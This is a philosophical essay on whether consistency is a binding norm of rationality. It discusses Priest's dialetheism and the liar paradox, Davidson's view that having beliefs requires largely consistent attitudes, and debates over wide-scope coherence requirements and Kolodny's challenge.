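Priest (2026), in *Paraconsistency and its Possibilities*, recalls Wittgenstein's prediction that people would one day be "proud of having emancipated themselves from consistency". Priest himself abandons consistency only in part. He has always distinguished dialetheism, a word he and Richard Routley coined in 1981 for the view that some contradictions are true, from trivialism, the view that everything is true.

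His main example is the liar paradox, which goes back to the ancient Greek philosopher Eubulides and concerns the sentence "This sentence is false". If the sentence is true, then what it says is correct, so it is false. If it is false, then what it says is correct, so it is true. Assuming that every sentence is either true or false, this one is both.

We can drop that assumption and put the liar in a third class of sentences that are neither true nor false, but "This sentence is not true" brings the problem back. If that sentence is in the third class, it is not true. Anyone who uttered it would be claiming exactly that, so it is true after all. If we add a fourth class, "This sentence is false, or in the third class, or in the fourth" causes the same trouble. Logicians call these revenge paradoxes.

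The reasoning depends on the seemingly obvious principle that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski blamed the paradoxes on languages in which this principle applies to the language's own sentences. He proposed a hierarchy in which one can discuss the truth of sentences in one language only in a richer language above it. But he did not think this solution worked for natural languages such as English, in which people also discuss the truth of English sentences. Some later theories keep a single language and restrict the principle or the logic instead.

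Priest keeps the principle unrestricted and accepts that the liar sentence is both true and false. He uses a paraconsistent logic, which stops this contradiction from implying everything else. He reports that, with suitable arrangements, no contradictions arise in arithmetic or among "grounded" sentences. Roughly, a sentence is grounded if its truth can be settled by tracing it back to sentences that do not mention truth. "It is true that Brisbane is in Australia" is grounded, but the liar sentence is not, because tracing it leads only back to itself.

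Priest argues for preferring this theory by considering what makes any theory worth believing. He asks readers to imagine a thoughtful flat-earther who says that ships reported to have sailed around the earth went in a circle on a flat surface, and who explains away photographs from space by saying that light bends up there or that the CIA faked the flight. The flat-earther's beliefs may be perfectly consistent, but he is irrational because he keeps inventing hypotheses to protect his view from the evidence. Consistency is therefore only one virtue of a theory, along with simplicity, the power to explain and solve problems, and freedom from ad hoc assumptions. When these conflict, Priest thinks the others can together outweigh consistency. He believes this has happened with theories of truth, because the consistent ones are complicated and contrived and still seem to face revenge paradoxes.

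This is a reasonable way to compare theories, but their scores are closer than Priest suggests. Haskell Curry discovered a paradox related to the liar that contains no negation. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then everything is true".

1. Suppose that C is true.
2. Then if C is true, everything is true. (By the principle about truth.)
3. So everything is true. (From lines 1 and 2.)
4. Dropping the supposition, we have shown that if C is true, everything is true.
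5. But that is C itself, so C is true.
6. So everything is true. (From lines 4 and 5.)

A dialetheist cannot accept this conclusion, because it is trivialism. The usual response is to weaken the logic of "if" by giving up the rule that takes us from "if A, then if A then B" to "if A then B". The proof relies on this rule because it twice uses the supposition that C is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that stronger versions of Curry's paradox seem to need further restrictions. Dialetheists set out to keep every obvious principle about truth, but they have to give up some rather obvious principles about "if", and they can no longer claim to treat all the paradoxes in the same simple way.

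Parsons (1990), one of Priest's critics, granted in *True Contradictions* that Priest had shown, as clearly as anyone could, that one can coherently hold some sentences to be both true and false. Most philosophers still reject this view, and a coherent view can be wrong, but holding it does not mean abandoning reason.

Dialetheists also disagree about how many contradictions are true. According to PhilPapers, Priest finds them in many areas of life, including moments of change, while Beall defends a more modest version. Priest asks whether a man walking through a doorway is in the room at the instant his centre of gravity passes the middle of the door. Symmetry rules out a simple yes or no, and Priest argues that "neither" also leads to a contradiction, so he concludes that the man both is and is not in the room. This example is less persuasive than the liar paradox, because "in the room"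 may have no precise meaning at that instant.

Priest nevertheless thinks that true contradictions are rare, and argues for this from disjunctive syllogism. People use the rule constantly and it seldom misleads them, so the situations in which it fails, where a statement is both true and false and the conclusion is not true, must be uncommon. People reach plenty of untrue conclusions in other ways, so these situations must be uncommon because few statements are both true and false. The argument works best for statements that people reason about every day and can check afterwards, and Priest's exceptions are mostly of other kinds.

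### Refuting and disagreeing

People often refute a theory by deriving a contradiction from it. If it is sometimes right to believe a contradiction, the theory's defender could accept this one, and nobody would ever have to abandon a view.

Priest (1998) distinguishes believing some contradictions from believing all of them. A person who accepts a contradiction about the liar paradox has no reason to accept that Brisbane both is and is not in Australia. Because true contradictions are rare, any given contradiction is improbable, so deriving one from a theory counts heavily against the theory. Its defender must then re-examine her reasons and look for alternatives, and she may keep the theory only if the alternatives are worse. Priest says he would give up his own account of truth if he could save it only by making it as contrived as its rivals.

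A critic could go further and argue that if contradiction is the strongest possible reason against a claim, and even that is not always enough to reject it, then no weaker reason should ever be enough. Priest would deny that contradiction is the strongest reason. He says it would be insane to believe that he is a fried egg, though that belief involves no contradiction, and he thinks believing it is worse than believing that the liar sentence is both true and false.

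On Priest's view, deriving a contradiction from a theory no longer settles whether to reject it, and Priest doubts that anyone will find a general test for which contradictions are acceptable. But a demand for consistency never forced anyone to give up a favourite theory either. A flat-earther, for example, can always remove the contradiction by changing some other belief. Calling this irrational requires standards besides consistency, and a dialetheist can use those too.

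Parsons raised a different difficulty, about expressing disagreement. Suppose a friend says "Alice had spaghetti for dinner" and Priest replies "She did not". Ordinarily this would be a disagreement, but the friend may remember that Priest believes some statements together with their negations, and wonder whether he also believes that she did. Adding "That isn't true" does not help, since Priest might think the statement is also true.

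Adding "and she can't both have had it and not had it" does not help either. Ross Brady, also writing in the Priest and colleagues collection, describes a set theory in which every statement of the form "not both p and not-p" is a theorem, but so are some contradictions. Joining any of these contradictions to its negation, which is also a theorem, produces another contradiction. Priest's logic has the same feature, so he can assert the law of non-contradiction and still believe contradictions.

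Priest separates rejecting a statement from accepting its negation. To reject a statement is to refuse to believe it, and to deny it is to express that refusal. People often deny a statement by asserting its negation, but they can also use a tone of voice or thump the table. He argues that everyone needs this distinction, because a person who discovers that she believes both p and not-p has accepted not-p without rejecting p, and that is why she has a problem. A listener must work out from the context whether "She did not" is a denial or only asserts a negation, much as she works out whether "The door is open" is a remark or a request.

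This answers the question as Parsons asked it, but denial cannot do everything that an excluding "not" was supposed to do. Denial is an act and not part of the statement being denied. A speaker can deny that Alice had spaghetti, but she can't put her denial after an "if" and reason about what would follow. Dialetheists have proposed "If Alice had spaghetti, then everything is true" as a substitute, but this is much too strong, because even if Alice had no spaghetti, it would not have been absurd for her to have had some.

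### If some contradictions are true

Suppose Priest is right about the liar. Then Yudkowsky was wrong to think that inconsistency always indicates a mistake, because someone who believes the liar sentence is both true and false has not made one. Priest even holds that people ought to accept whatever they have good evidence for, so a person who has followed the argument ought to believe this contradiction. The rule against believing both p and not-p would have exceptions, and no one could identify them by logic alone.

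Even if Priest is right that some contradictions are true, consistency and inconsistency would not be on equal terms. A doctor with two conflicting records about penicillin would still gain by removing the inconsistency, just as on the traditional view, because one of the records is almost certainly not true. In the liar paradox, removing the contradiction would leave a reasoner worse off, since giving up either half would mean giving up a truth. Someone indifferent between consistency and inconsistency would misjudge both cases, because they would see nothing to gain or lose by removing the inconsistency.

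Dialetheists also treat some things as incompatible. Priest denies that p always excludes not-p, but he holds that nobody can both believe a statement and refuse to believe it, and he relies on this whenever he disagrees with anyone. Laura Goodship and David Ripley have suggested that a dialetheist might relax even this in some cases and both assert and deny the same thing. Ripley still treats agreement and disagreement as incompatible, and he would have to explain how to confine the resulting incoherence to a few cases.

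## Must a mind be mostly consistent to have beliefs at all?

Ripley needs a way to confine incoherence to a few cases. The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought incoherence had to be limited in this way. He held that a creature whose attitudes conflicted most of the time would have no beliefs or intentions, and so no attitudes that could conflict. If he is right, nobody could adopt inconsistency as a general standard, and consistency is part of what it is to have a mind.

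### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson (1982), in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, retells Sigmund Freud's story of a man who stumbles on a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and puts it where he found it. This looks odd until we learn what he believed at each stage and that he wanted to protect other walkers. Davidson holds that we explain an action by finding the beliefs and desires that caused it and made it reasonable from the agent's point of view.

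Speech is harder to interpret than action, because the interpreter needs to know what the words mean. Johnston describes the extreme case, which Davidson called radical interpretation, where the interpreter starts out knowing nothing about the speaker's language or beliefs. She needs to know what he believes to work out what his sentences mean, and vice versa. She can get started only by assuming that he perceives roughly what she does, believes mostly true things about it, draws simple inferences and is largely consistent. Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity. If the speaker says the same word whenever a rabbit runs past, she can guess that it means "rabbit", but her guess would have no basis if he were just as likely to think the animal wasn't a rabbit.

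Davidson thought the principle of charity reflected what beliefs are and was more than a convenience for interpreters. In a later essay, *Incoherence and Irrationality*, he gave the example of a belief that it is about to rain. Someone who has this belief and wants to stay dry will tend to pick up an umbrella. If he also believes that whenever it rains it pours, he will expect a downpour. Without any such connections, there would be little reason to call his state of mind a belief about rain.

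1. A belief is the belief it is partly because of how it relates to the subject's other beliefs, desires and actions, and to the world.
2. An interpreter can therefore attribute one belief only by attributing many others that fit with it.
3. If a subject's supposed beliefs mostly failed to fit together, she would have no grounds for attributing any of them.
4. A subject has only those beliefs that an interpreter could in principle attribute to him.
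5. So a subject whose supposed beliefs mostly failed to fit together would have no beliefs.

Step 4, which philosophers call interpretationism, is the most disputed, and many reject it. Johnston points out that if beliefs are representations stored in a language of thought, there is no obvious reason why a mind could not store both a sentence and its negation. A defender of this view still has to explain what makes a stored sentence a belief about rain. If the answer is its role in reasoning and action, something like Davidson's conclusion follows even without step 4. If a causal link with actual rain is enough, the need for consistency largely disappears. Davidson thought that causal links to the world help identify a belief but are not enough on their own.

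The argument allows for a great deal of error. Davidson once came home from work at Princeton, walked into the house next door by mistake and found his neighbour's wife there. When she offered him a drink, he thought it was exceptionally kind of her to do so in his own house. He decided that his wife had moved the furniture and bought some more, and realised where he was only when he saw that the room was a mirror image of his own. We can easily follow his thinking because each new belief fitted the mistaken one he started with, and because he was right about what chairs and drinks are.

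### Carlos and the driving test

Davidson also thought that a person could hold two directly contradictory beliefs. In his example, as Johnston reports it, a man called Carlos is about to take a driving test. Carlos has failed twice and his instructor is discouraging, so he believes, with good reason, that he will fail. But the thought is painful, and the pain leads him to believe also that he will pass.

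These two beliefs contradict each other only if they are about the same test. Each must therefore belong to what Davidson called a "vast and identical network" of beliefs about tests and related matters, including that an examiner decides the result and that a person who fails may not drive alone. If Carlos's optimistic belief came with quite different beliefs about what a test is, it would be about something else and would not contradict the other. Davidson's case thus depends on Carlos being consistent about nearly everything connected with the test.

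If B(p) stands for "Carlos believes that he will pass", then both B(p) and B(not-p) are true of him. Davidson denied that an interpreter can infer from B(not-p) that Carlos does *not* believe he will pass. She would contradict herself, since she has already said that he does. He also denied that she can combine the two beliefs into B(p and not-p), the single belief that Carlos will both pass and not pass. He thought that a person can believe each of two statements without believing them jointly. He also thought that nobody can believe a statement of the form "p and not-p" while appreciating that it has that form, so an interpreter who attributes such a belief has made a mistake herself.

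Carlos can therefore keep both beliefs only as long as he does not put them together. Davidson concluded that the mind must have compartments, an idea later philosophers developed into theories of fragmentation. He thought that neither compartment had to be unconscious, but that Carlos could not survey both at once without losing one of the beliefs.

The ban on believing "p and not-p" is too strict if it applies to everyone. Priest believes that the liar sentence is both true and false, knows that this belief has the form "p and not-p", and has defended it for decades. It would be uncharitable to decide that he must mean something else. His belief is intelligible because he can say why he holds it and what he does not infer from it. Carlos could not give such an explanation for believing that he will both pass and not pass. Davidson's rule is plausible for ordinary statements about driving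 tests, because nobody can explain believing a contradiction about them in this way.

### When both beliefs are in view

Wooram Lee defends a stronger thesis in *The Real Myth of Coherence* (2022). He argues that a person cannot violate the requirements of coherence when all the relevant beliefs and intentions are occurrent, meaning active in her mind at the moment rather than merely stored. If they clashed, she would not count as having them. The requirements therefore describe how believing and intending work, rather than setting norms that anyone could break.

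Lee's evidence is that some reports of attitudes make no sense. Suppose someone tells us that Carlos is actively judging, at the same moment, both that he will pass and that he will not. We would be more inclined to wonder what the speaker meant than to think Carlos foolish. Perhaps the speaker meant that Carlos is wavering, or that he hopes to pass but expects to fail.

However, a report can sound senseless and still be true. G. E. Moore's example was "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Nobody can sensibly say this, yet it is true of anyone who is unaware of the rain. Reports about other people avoid this problem, and the one about Carlos still sounds wrong, so Lee's evidence carries some weight. But it comes from the simplest contradictions. A report that a student is thinking about five axioms and accepts all of them makes sense, even if a long proof would show that they are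 inconsistent.

Alex Worsnip's proposal is more cautious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that having certain attitudes involves being disposed to revise them if one becomes fully aware that they clash. If the shopper with the bike is fully aware of the clash and has no inclination to change anything, arguably she does not intend to go shopping. Because Worsnip requires only a disposition, he can allow that people sometimes fail to act on it. But the Encyclopedia notes that his account has trouble with people who hold contradictory beliefs and aren't disposed to revise them because they accept a non-classical logic. It also has trouble with weakness of will, as when someone is fully aware that she ought to stop arguing and go to bed, but stays up with no inclination to change her mind or her plans. Worsnip must apparently say either that this never happens or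 that it isn't incoherent.

### If nobody can break the rule

Constitutive views, on which a person must be consistent to have beliefs, face a dilemma. If inconsistency is impossible, nobody can be guilty of it. If it is possible, a person can have beliefs without being consistent, so the fact that she has beliefs doesn't explain what is wrong with being inconsistent.

Fink, in *A constitutive account of ‘rationality requires’*, asks what it means to say that rationality requires a person not to believe that Oslo both is and is not the capital of Austria. One answer is that avoiding this belief is necessary for having fully coherent attitudes. Fink thinks that this isn't enough, because breaking a requirement should also affect how we evaluate the person, and he is inclined to say that it opens her to warranted criticism. If Davidson is right, nobody who understood the sentence about Oslo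 could believe it, so a rule against believing it would be useless because nobody could break it. John Broome, by contrast, suggests that believing such a conjunction is irrational, which presumably means that someone could believe it.

Symons argues in *Explaining the Virtue of Consistency* that any organism must behave with some consistency, since one that kept frustrating its own behaviour would die. But we don't praise a bacterium for being consistent or blame it when it fails. Symons thinks praise and blame make sense only once there are creatures that could do otherwise.

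Lee accepts the first half of the dilemma and gives up the idea that the requirements are norms. His view allows this, but his thesis then has little bearing on most real inconsistencies. The hospital's doctor may have read one record on Monday and the other on Thursday, and believed both. As long as she never thinks of both at once, Lee's principle does not apply to her and gives nobody grounds to tell her that something is wrong.

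The usual answer is that being largely consistent is part of what it is to have beliefs, while consistency in any particular case is a norm that people can break. The handball rule in football is similar, since it helps define the game but players can still break it. Davidson held this view of consistency. He wrote that an agent must conform to the basic norms of rationality most of the time, and that this makes irrationality possible, because a person who departs from those norms is departing from her own standards.

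This escapes the dilemma, but it doesn't yet explain why a particular inconsistency is a fault. People have to eat on most days to live, but that doesn't make it wrong to skip lunch. Similarly, if a mind needs most of its beliefs to fit together, Carlos easily meets that condition despite one contradiction about a driving test.

Davidson would answer that Carlos has gone against a principle he accepts. In *Deception and Division* he explained that accepting a principle of reasoning is mainly a matter of thinking in a pattern that conforms to it, whether or not one could state it. But a pattern is not necessarily a standard. A woman who always walks to work by the canal has done nothing wrong when she takes the main road. As a further condition, Davidson suggested that people who accept a principle may conform to it more when they have more time to think, less emotional investment in the conclusion,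 or someone to question them patiently. If Carlos would drop his hopeful belief after a calm conversation, that is good evidence that he counts it as a mistake. The criticism then depends on how he would respond to having the contradiction pointed out, and it would not apply to someone who considered the matter calmly and saw good reason to leave her beliefs alone.

### Johnston's reply

Johnston accepts Davidson's general picture, including interpretationism and the need for a largely consistent background. She rejects his claim that people cannot hold beliefs they know to be inconsistent. On her reading, he thinks such a set of beliefs is too irrational for any interpreter to attribute. She replies that interpreters attribute beliefs for different purposes, and that consistency matters more for some purposes than others.

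Her example is a voter who at first supports a local cigarette tax because smokers use more public funds. Then the voter reads an opinion piece arguing that parking tickets are an unfair tax on people with low incomes, looks up what smokers earn, and ends up opposing the cigarette tax. When a stranger asks her why, she says that it would unfairly tax people with less money. She might tell the longer story to a friend who cannot make up his mind. The short answer gives her justification, and an interpreter who wants to assess it should expect it to be consistent. The longer story explains how she reached her view, and it may include attitudes that were never fully consistent with one another.

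Johnston then discusses a case from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, in which a woman resolves for the fourth time to give up smoking. Her record is good evidence that she will smoke again. Johnston thinks her resolution gives her a different kind of reason to believe that she won't, since whether she smokes is up to her. An interpreter who insists on consistency must leave out one of these beliefs, which makes everything she infers from it harder to understand. She appears to ignore her history if we leave out the pessimistic belief, and not to take her decision seriously if we leave out the hopeful one. The principle of charity tells interpreters to make the best sense of a person overall, and Johnston argues that this sometimes means attributing both beliefs, even when the person knows that they conflict.

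She also objects to Davidson's view that someone who sees that two of her beliefs contradict each other can no longer have both. People often notice such a conflict and then have to work out what to do about it, so it seems they must still have both beliefs for a while after noticing.

This last argument is the more persuasive. Davidson could answer that the woman has suspended both beliefs while she thinks. That is surely right in some cases, but it is hard to believe that everyone who discovers a conflict between two long-held convictions immediately stops holding one of them. The smoking case is weaker, because her resolution may be an intention and not a belief. Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls cognitivists, think that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Others deny this, and if they are right, she may intend to stop while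 believing that she will fail, which would put her attitudes in tension without giving her contradictory beliefs.

Johnston also considers the suggestion that such people merely *accept* one or both of the conflicting claims, that is, use them in reasoning without believing them. She is willing to let others reserve the word "belief" for something tied more closely to truth. In that case, she says, those who want to know how people reason should study acceptance, because that is what guides people from day to day.

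Johnston admits that her view has an awkward consequence. If the woman believes that she will smoke and that she won't, and knows that she believes both, we would expect her to infer that she will both smoke and not smoke. Johnston must either accept that the woman believes this contradiction or explain why she doesn't take this simple step. Johnston finds the second option more appealing, since anyone who allows inconsistent beliefs must already restrict what people may infer from them, to avoid explosion.

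### How much consistency this secures

Neither Davidson nor Johnston says exactly how much consistency a mind needs. Johnston does suggest that a direct contradiction counts for more than a conflict that takes many steps to derive, and that an inconsistency is worse the more beliefs would have to be given up before the rest could all be true. Christopher Cherniak, whom Fink cites, asks only that an agent be disposed to satisfy some basic requirements reliably.

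These demands are modest. A historian might have ten thousand beliefs about the French Revolution, including two hundred separate pairs that contradict each other and no other conflicts. Giving up one belief from each pair would make the rest consistent and leave her with 9,800. An interpreter could easily tell what she thinks about the Revolution, so Davidson's argument cannot show that she must remove any of the contradictions. At most, Lee and Worsnip could add that the simplest contradictions would be hard to keep if she thought about both beliefs together.

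The argument is much more effective against the idea that inconsistency is an equally good standard. When someone accused Davidson's father of contradicting himself, he would sometimes reply, "I'll contradict myself if I want to." He could do this about a particular remark and his family would still understand him. If he had contradicted himself in everything he said, they could not have worked out what he believed, and on Davidson's view he would have had no beliefs. A believer can't choose between consistency and inconsistency as general policies, because only a largely consistent creature can choose anything.

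Symons bases a different constitutive claim on social life. He argues that people can keep taking part in conversations, loving relationships, education and markets only if they aim to be consistent. On this view, someone who doesn't care about consistency could still have beliefs, but others would gradually stop being able to deal with her. This version avoids the dilemma because she can fail to be consistent. It also makes the authority of consistency depend on its consequences for her, so she has a reason to be consistent only where she would lose something by being inconsistent.

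## Is there a reason to be consistent apart from the evidence?

Most people would find something wrong with a person's contradictory beliefs, even if the contradiction did her no harm. This suggests that consistency matters for more than its consequences. One explanation is that evidence never supports both sides of a contradiction, so she must have believed something without good evidence. But then her mistake is in how she treated the evidence, and it is unclear what a demand for consistency adds. Philosophers who think it does add something have proposed separate requirements of coherence, which a person can break whatever her evidence is.

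### The man who thinks he is Superman

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from Daniel Fogal. Ali believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. If he also believes that he cannot fly, he seems to have made a further mistake. One possible explanation is that his first two beliefs give him a strong reason to believe that he can fly, and he ignores it. But he has no evidence that he is Superman, so on this explanation he would gain a good reason for one absurd belief merely by adopting another. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Broome points out that it would let any belief make itself reasonable, the same problem Sgaravatti found in Pinder's claim about reasons.

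Stephen Darwall discussed the same problem for intentions in 1983. In a version of his example, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes this requires using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Many philosophers thought that all of a person's reasons depend on their desires or ends. Jo's case seemed to support them, because if it is irrational for Jo not to intend to use the cleaver, Jo's aim must have created a reason to use it. Darwall answered that Jo's attitudes are incoherent, which is different from failing to respond to a reason and implies nothing about what reasons Jo has. Jo can remove the incoherence by giving up the plan to kill Jay, just as Ali can make his beliefs consistent by admitting that he isn't Superman.

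### Wide scope and narrow scope

The bootstrapping problem arises again unless we state the requirement carefully. Daoust (2023), in *Coherence, First-Personal Deliberation, and Crossword Puzzles*, imagines Luke, who knows that a terrifying flock of turkeys is on Quincy Street. Luke believes both that it is unsafe to walk there and that it is safe. Let p be "Quincy Street is safe", let B(p) mean that Luke believes p, and let R(...) mean that rationality requires something of him. The rule against contradictory beliefs then has two forms.

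- Narrow scope: if B(p), then R(not B(not-p)).
- Wide scope: R(not both B(p) and B(not-p)).

On the narrow-scope version, because Luke believes that the street is safe, he must stop believing that it is unsafe, even though his evidence supports that belief. The rule holds for every statement, so because he believes that the street is unsafe, he must also stop believing that it is safe. To obey fully, he would have to give up both beliefs. The wide-scope version, which Way states in *Reasons and Rationality* as a ban on the combination, requires only that Luke not hold both. He can comply by dropping either one, and his evidence about the turkeys can settle which.

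The difference matters if people have a reason to do whatever rationality requires. On the narrow-scope version, Luke's groundless belief would then give him a reason to drop a well-founded one, just as Ali's belief gave him a reason to think he can fly. The wide-scope version avoids this because it only forbids holding the two beliefs together, which does not by itself imply that someone who holds the first must drop the second.

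Kieran Setiya raised a difficulty for the wide-scope version too. At the start of an evening, a woman can comply with the rule against drinking and driving by not drinking or by not driving, but after three glasses of wine she can comply only by not driving. Similarly, if Luke cannot shake off his belief that the street is safe, he can be consistent only by ceasing to believe that it is dangerous. A reason to be consistent would then seem to give him a reason to stop believing that. Broome rejects the principle behind this step, that a reason to do something is always a reason to take the necessary means to it. Michael Bratman suggests instead that the reason to be coherent lapses when a person cannot change her attitudes.

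Defenders of narrow scope, including Mark Schroeder and Niko Kolodny, object that the wide-scope version treats every way of complying alike. Someone who thinks her evidence supports p, but does not yet believe p, should come to believe it. It would be odd for her to change her mind about the evidence just because she lacks the belief. This objection is fair for requirements that connect a belief with an opinion about evidence, but it has little force against the rule about p and not-p, since neither of those beliefs is a judgment about the other.

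### Kolodny's challenge

In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Kolodny asked what reason anyone has to satisfy requirements like consistency. When Luke wonders whether Quincy Street is safe, he should think about the turkeys. If he does, he will believe only that the street is unsafe, so his beliefs will be consistent without his trying to make them so. If he cares only about consistency, he may keep the wrong belief and walk into the flock. According to Daoust (2020), Kolodny thinks that having true beliefs is what matters epistemically, and a person's beliefs can be consistent and all false.

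Kolodny also argued that coherence should play no part in deliberation. Daoust sets out the argument with some improvements by Alex Worsnip. If Luke counts the turkeys as one reason to believe that the street is unsafe, and then counts the belief's fit with his opinion of the evidence as a second reason, he has counted the turkeys twice. A clash between two beliefs also isn't evidence that either one in particular is false, just as an offer of money for believing that Donald is smart isn't evidence that he is. But money is at least worth having, while it isn't clear that coherent attitudes are always valuable.

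Pinto observes that an inconsistent set of beliefs must contain a falsehood, but this only partly answers the question. Luke can infer that at least one of his two beliefs is false, but the observation counts equally against both, so he still needs the evidence to find out which to drop.

Others have looked for a further purpose that consistency serves. Bratman suggests that coherent attitudes help people govern themselves, Christine Korsgaard suggests that people need them to be agents at all, and Carl Mildenberger suggests that they make people interpretable. Each proposal works only if coherence always serves the purpose and everyone always has a reason to pursue that purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no proposal has clearly met both conditions. Davidson's argument about interpretation illustrates the difficulty of meeting the first, since we can interpret Luke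 easily enough despite his one contradiction about a street.

A more modest reply is that people benefit from a general habit of being coherent, even if they sometimes have no reason to be. Kolodny (2008), in *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?*, calls the belief in requirements of this kind the "Myth of Formal Coherence", and argues that nobody has shown even the habit to be useful. An example, which is not Kolodny's, shows how the habit could fail to help. Suppose that exactly one of the cook's three beliefs about her cooking is false, and score each true belief +1 and each false one −1. She starts with a score of 1. If she restores consistency by dropping a belief at random, she has a 1/3 chance of dropping the false one and scoring 2, and a 2/3 chance of dropping a true one and scoring 0. Her average score would be 2/3, which is lower than if she had kept all three beliefs. In this example,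 dropping a belief at random improves her average score only if a false belief is more than twice as bad as a true one is good.

The cook can improve her chances by checking the pan, but then she is relying on evidence. If she always followed her evidence, she would gain nothing from a separate habit of being consistent. This is awkward for anyone who treats consistency as a heuristic, since people follow heuristics for their results. But it counts only against the crude rule of removing clashes between beliefs in any way one can. People don't review all their evidence all the time, and a clash can show them which beliefs to check, so a habit of checking beliefs that clash could still be useful.

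Kolodny still has to explain why inconsistency looks like a separate fault, and his answer is that people have opinions about their reasons. If Luke thinks his evidence conclusively supports believing that the street is unsafe, from his own point of view he ought to believe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structural Rationality*, Kolodny accepts requirements not to go against one's own judgement in this way. He rejects only those that demand formal coherence as such, including the ban on inconsistent beliefs. But Luke could believe both that the street is safe and that it is unsafe without having any opinion about his evidence, and other people would still see that he had made a mistake.

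### Incoherence as a guaranteed mistake

Benjamin Kiesewetter and others explain what these people see without appealing to Luke's opinions about his evidence. They hold that a combination of attitudes is incoherent if, in every possible situation, the person's reasons would fail to support at least one of them. No evidence could adequately support believing both that the street is safe and that it is not. We therefore know that Luke has an unsupported belief before we learn anything about turkeys, just as an auditor who finds two different totals for the same column knows that one is wrong before adding it up. For the same reason, Ravi's critics can agree that he must give up one of his beliefs about taxes, even though they disagree about whether any taxes are legitimate.

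The guarantee account doesn't require a separate reason to be consistent. Luke already has a reason to give up whichever belief his evidence fails to support, and asking why he should do so is asking for a reason to do what he has reason to do. Inconsistency is still more than an ordinary mistake, because someone who knows nothing about the evidence can detect it but can't detect most unsupported beliefs. The guarantee that an inconsistent set contains an unsupported belief is less secure for larger sets, since the paradox of the preface suggests that evidence can support every member of such a set.

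Credences are a harder case. Suppose the evidence about tomorrow's weather is too imprecise to support only one credence in rain, and permits either 0.60 or 0.61. It then also permits a credence in no rain of either 0.40 or 0.39.

| Choice | Rain | No rain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First permitted pair | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Second permitted pair | 0.61 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Mixed pair | 0.61 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

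The evidence permits each credence in the mixed pair on its own, but together they break the rule that the two must sum to 1. The combination is therefore incoherent even though each attitude in it has support. Julia Staffel used this case to argue against the view that all requirements of rationality come from reasons.

One reply, defended by Roger White and Ginger Schultheis, is that the same evidence never allows different responses. It is hard to believe that a few clouds and a falling barometer make a credence of 0.60 right and 0.61 wrong, but perhaps they support a range of values, and the person should have an imprecise credence. Errol Lord suggests instead that adopting one credence can change which others a person has reason to adopt. Once she has settled on 0.61 for rain, only 0.39 will do for no rain. This gives the right result, but it comes close to saying that merely adopting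 a credence can create reasons, which philosophers wanted to avoid in Ali's case.

A defender could also say that reasons sometimes apply to combinations of attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to go to a job interview and to wear swim shorts tomorrow. Either plan may be sensible on its own, but the two together are not. Similarly, the evidence might support two pairs of credences without supporting every mixture of them. But then we can no longer define incoherence by the failure of some single attitude, so the theory loses much of its simplicity.

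Intentions raise a similar problem. A woman may have good enough reasons to go to the supermarket without being required to go, so she may also be free not to get on her bike. If she intends to go and knows she needs the bike, but does not intend to use it, none of these attitudes is wrong on its own. Kiesewetter answers that people who keep intentions they will not carry out tend to waste time and effort. That seems right about the shopper, but it is less obvious what someone loses by having credences that sum to 1.01. Arguments from betting and from accuracy are attempts to identify such a loss.

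These difficulties don't affect the simplest case. Evidence that allows a credence of either 0.60 or 0.61 in rain does not allow someone to believe outright both that it will rain and that it won't. The guarantee account seems sufficient for plain contradictions about the weather or a street.

### Ruling out combinations in advance

Broome thinks that coherence is required in its own right and that rationality is nothing more than coherence. In his example, Lois is about to eat a piece of fish and doesn't know that it contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but Lois isn't irrational if she eats it. Broome concludes that rationality depends only on a person's state of mind, while a person's reasons also depend on the world. His opponents reply that rationality depends on the reasons available to the person, and that Lois had no way of knowing about the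 salmonella.

Even if Broome is right about Lois, he has shown only that being rational differs from responding to reasons, not that anyone has a reason to be rational. Daoust notes that Broome is convinced there is such a reason but has not found a satisfactory argument for it. Nicholas Southwood thinks the search is misguided. H. A. Prichard argued in 1912 that nobody can justify morality by appealing to something outside it, and Southwood takes a similar view of coherence. The comparison is not very persuasive, because most people need no further reason to avoid cruelty, whereas someone who learns that two of her idle beliefs conflict can sensibly ask why she should care.

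Worsnip offers a more detailed defence. He agrees with Kolodny that when Luke weighs the case for believing that the street is safe, he should think about turkeys and not about coherence. But deliberation starts earlier, with a list of options. Daoust divides it into three steps: identifying the available or legitimate options, finding the reasons for and against each, and choosing. Someone planning her day may consider going to the park or visiting a friend, but she does not list "go to the park and don't go to the park" as an option and weigh its advantages. Worsnip thinks we should treat incoherent combinations of beliefs as off-limits in the same way. Luke can believe that the street is safe, believe that it is unsafe, or suspend judgement. Coherence limits his options without adding weight to any of them, so he does not count the same evidence twice.

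This works well for the credences. The evidence permits the pair 0.60 and 0.40 and the pair 0.61 and 0.39, but not the mixed pair. Worsnip can therefore explain what is wrong with the mixed pair without claiming that either number lacks support.

Worsnip still needs to explain why a combination of attitudes should be excluded from consideration. If the explanation is that no evidence could support it, he has only restated the guarantee account. In *What is (In)coherence?* he relies instead on our disposition to revise attitudes when we see that they clash. There would be little point in considering a combination that we could not comfortably hold while aware of the clash. But Priest knowingly believes a contradiction about the liar without difficulty, and he came to believe it by weighing arguments. A reasoner who ruled out every contradiction beforehand would never consider his case. The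 rule is sensible in the turkey example, but it cannot settle whether some contradictions are true.

Daoust doubts that coherence and evidence are as separate as both sides assume. He borrows the philosopher Susan Haack's comparison of justified belief to a crossword, in which the clues correspond to a person's experience and the answers already filled in correspond to her other beliefs. Suppose the clue is "Look hard at someone" and the answer has five letters. "Stare" and "glare" fit equally well until a crossing answer supplies L as the second letter. How strongly this supports "glare" depends on how good the crossing answer is, since a guess would give little support. Someone doing the puzzle cares whether her answers fit together, and checking this is part of how she works out which ones are correct.

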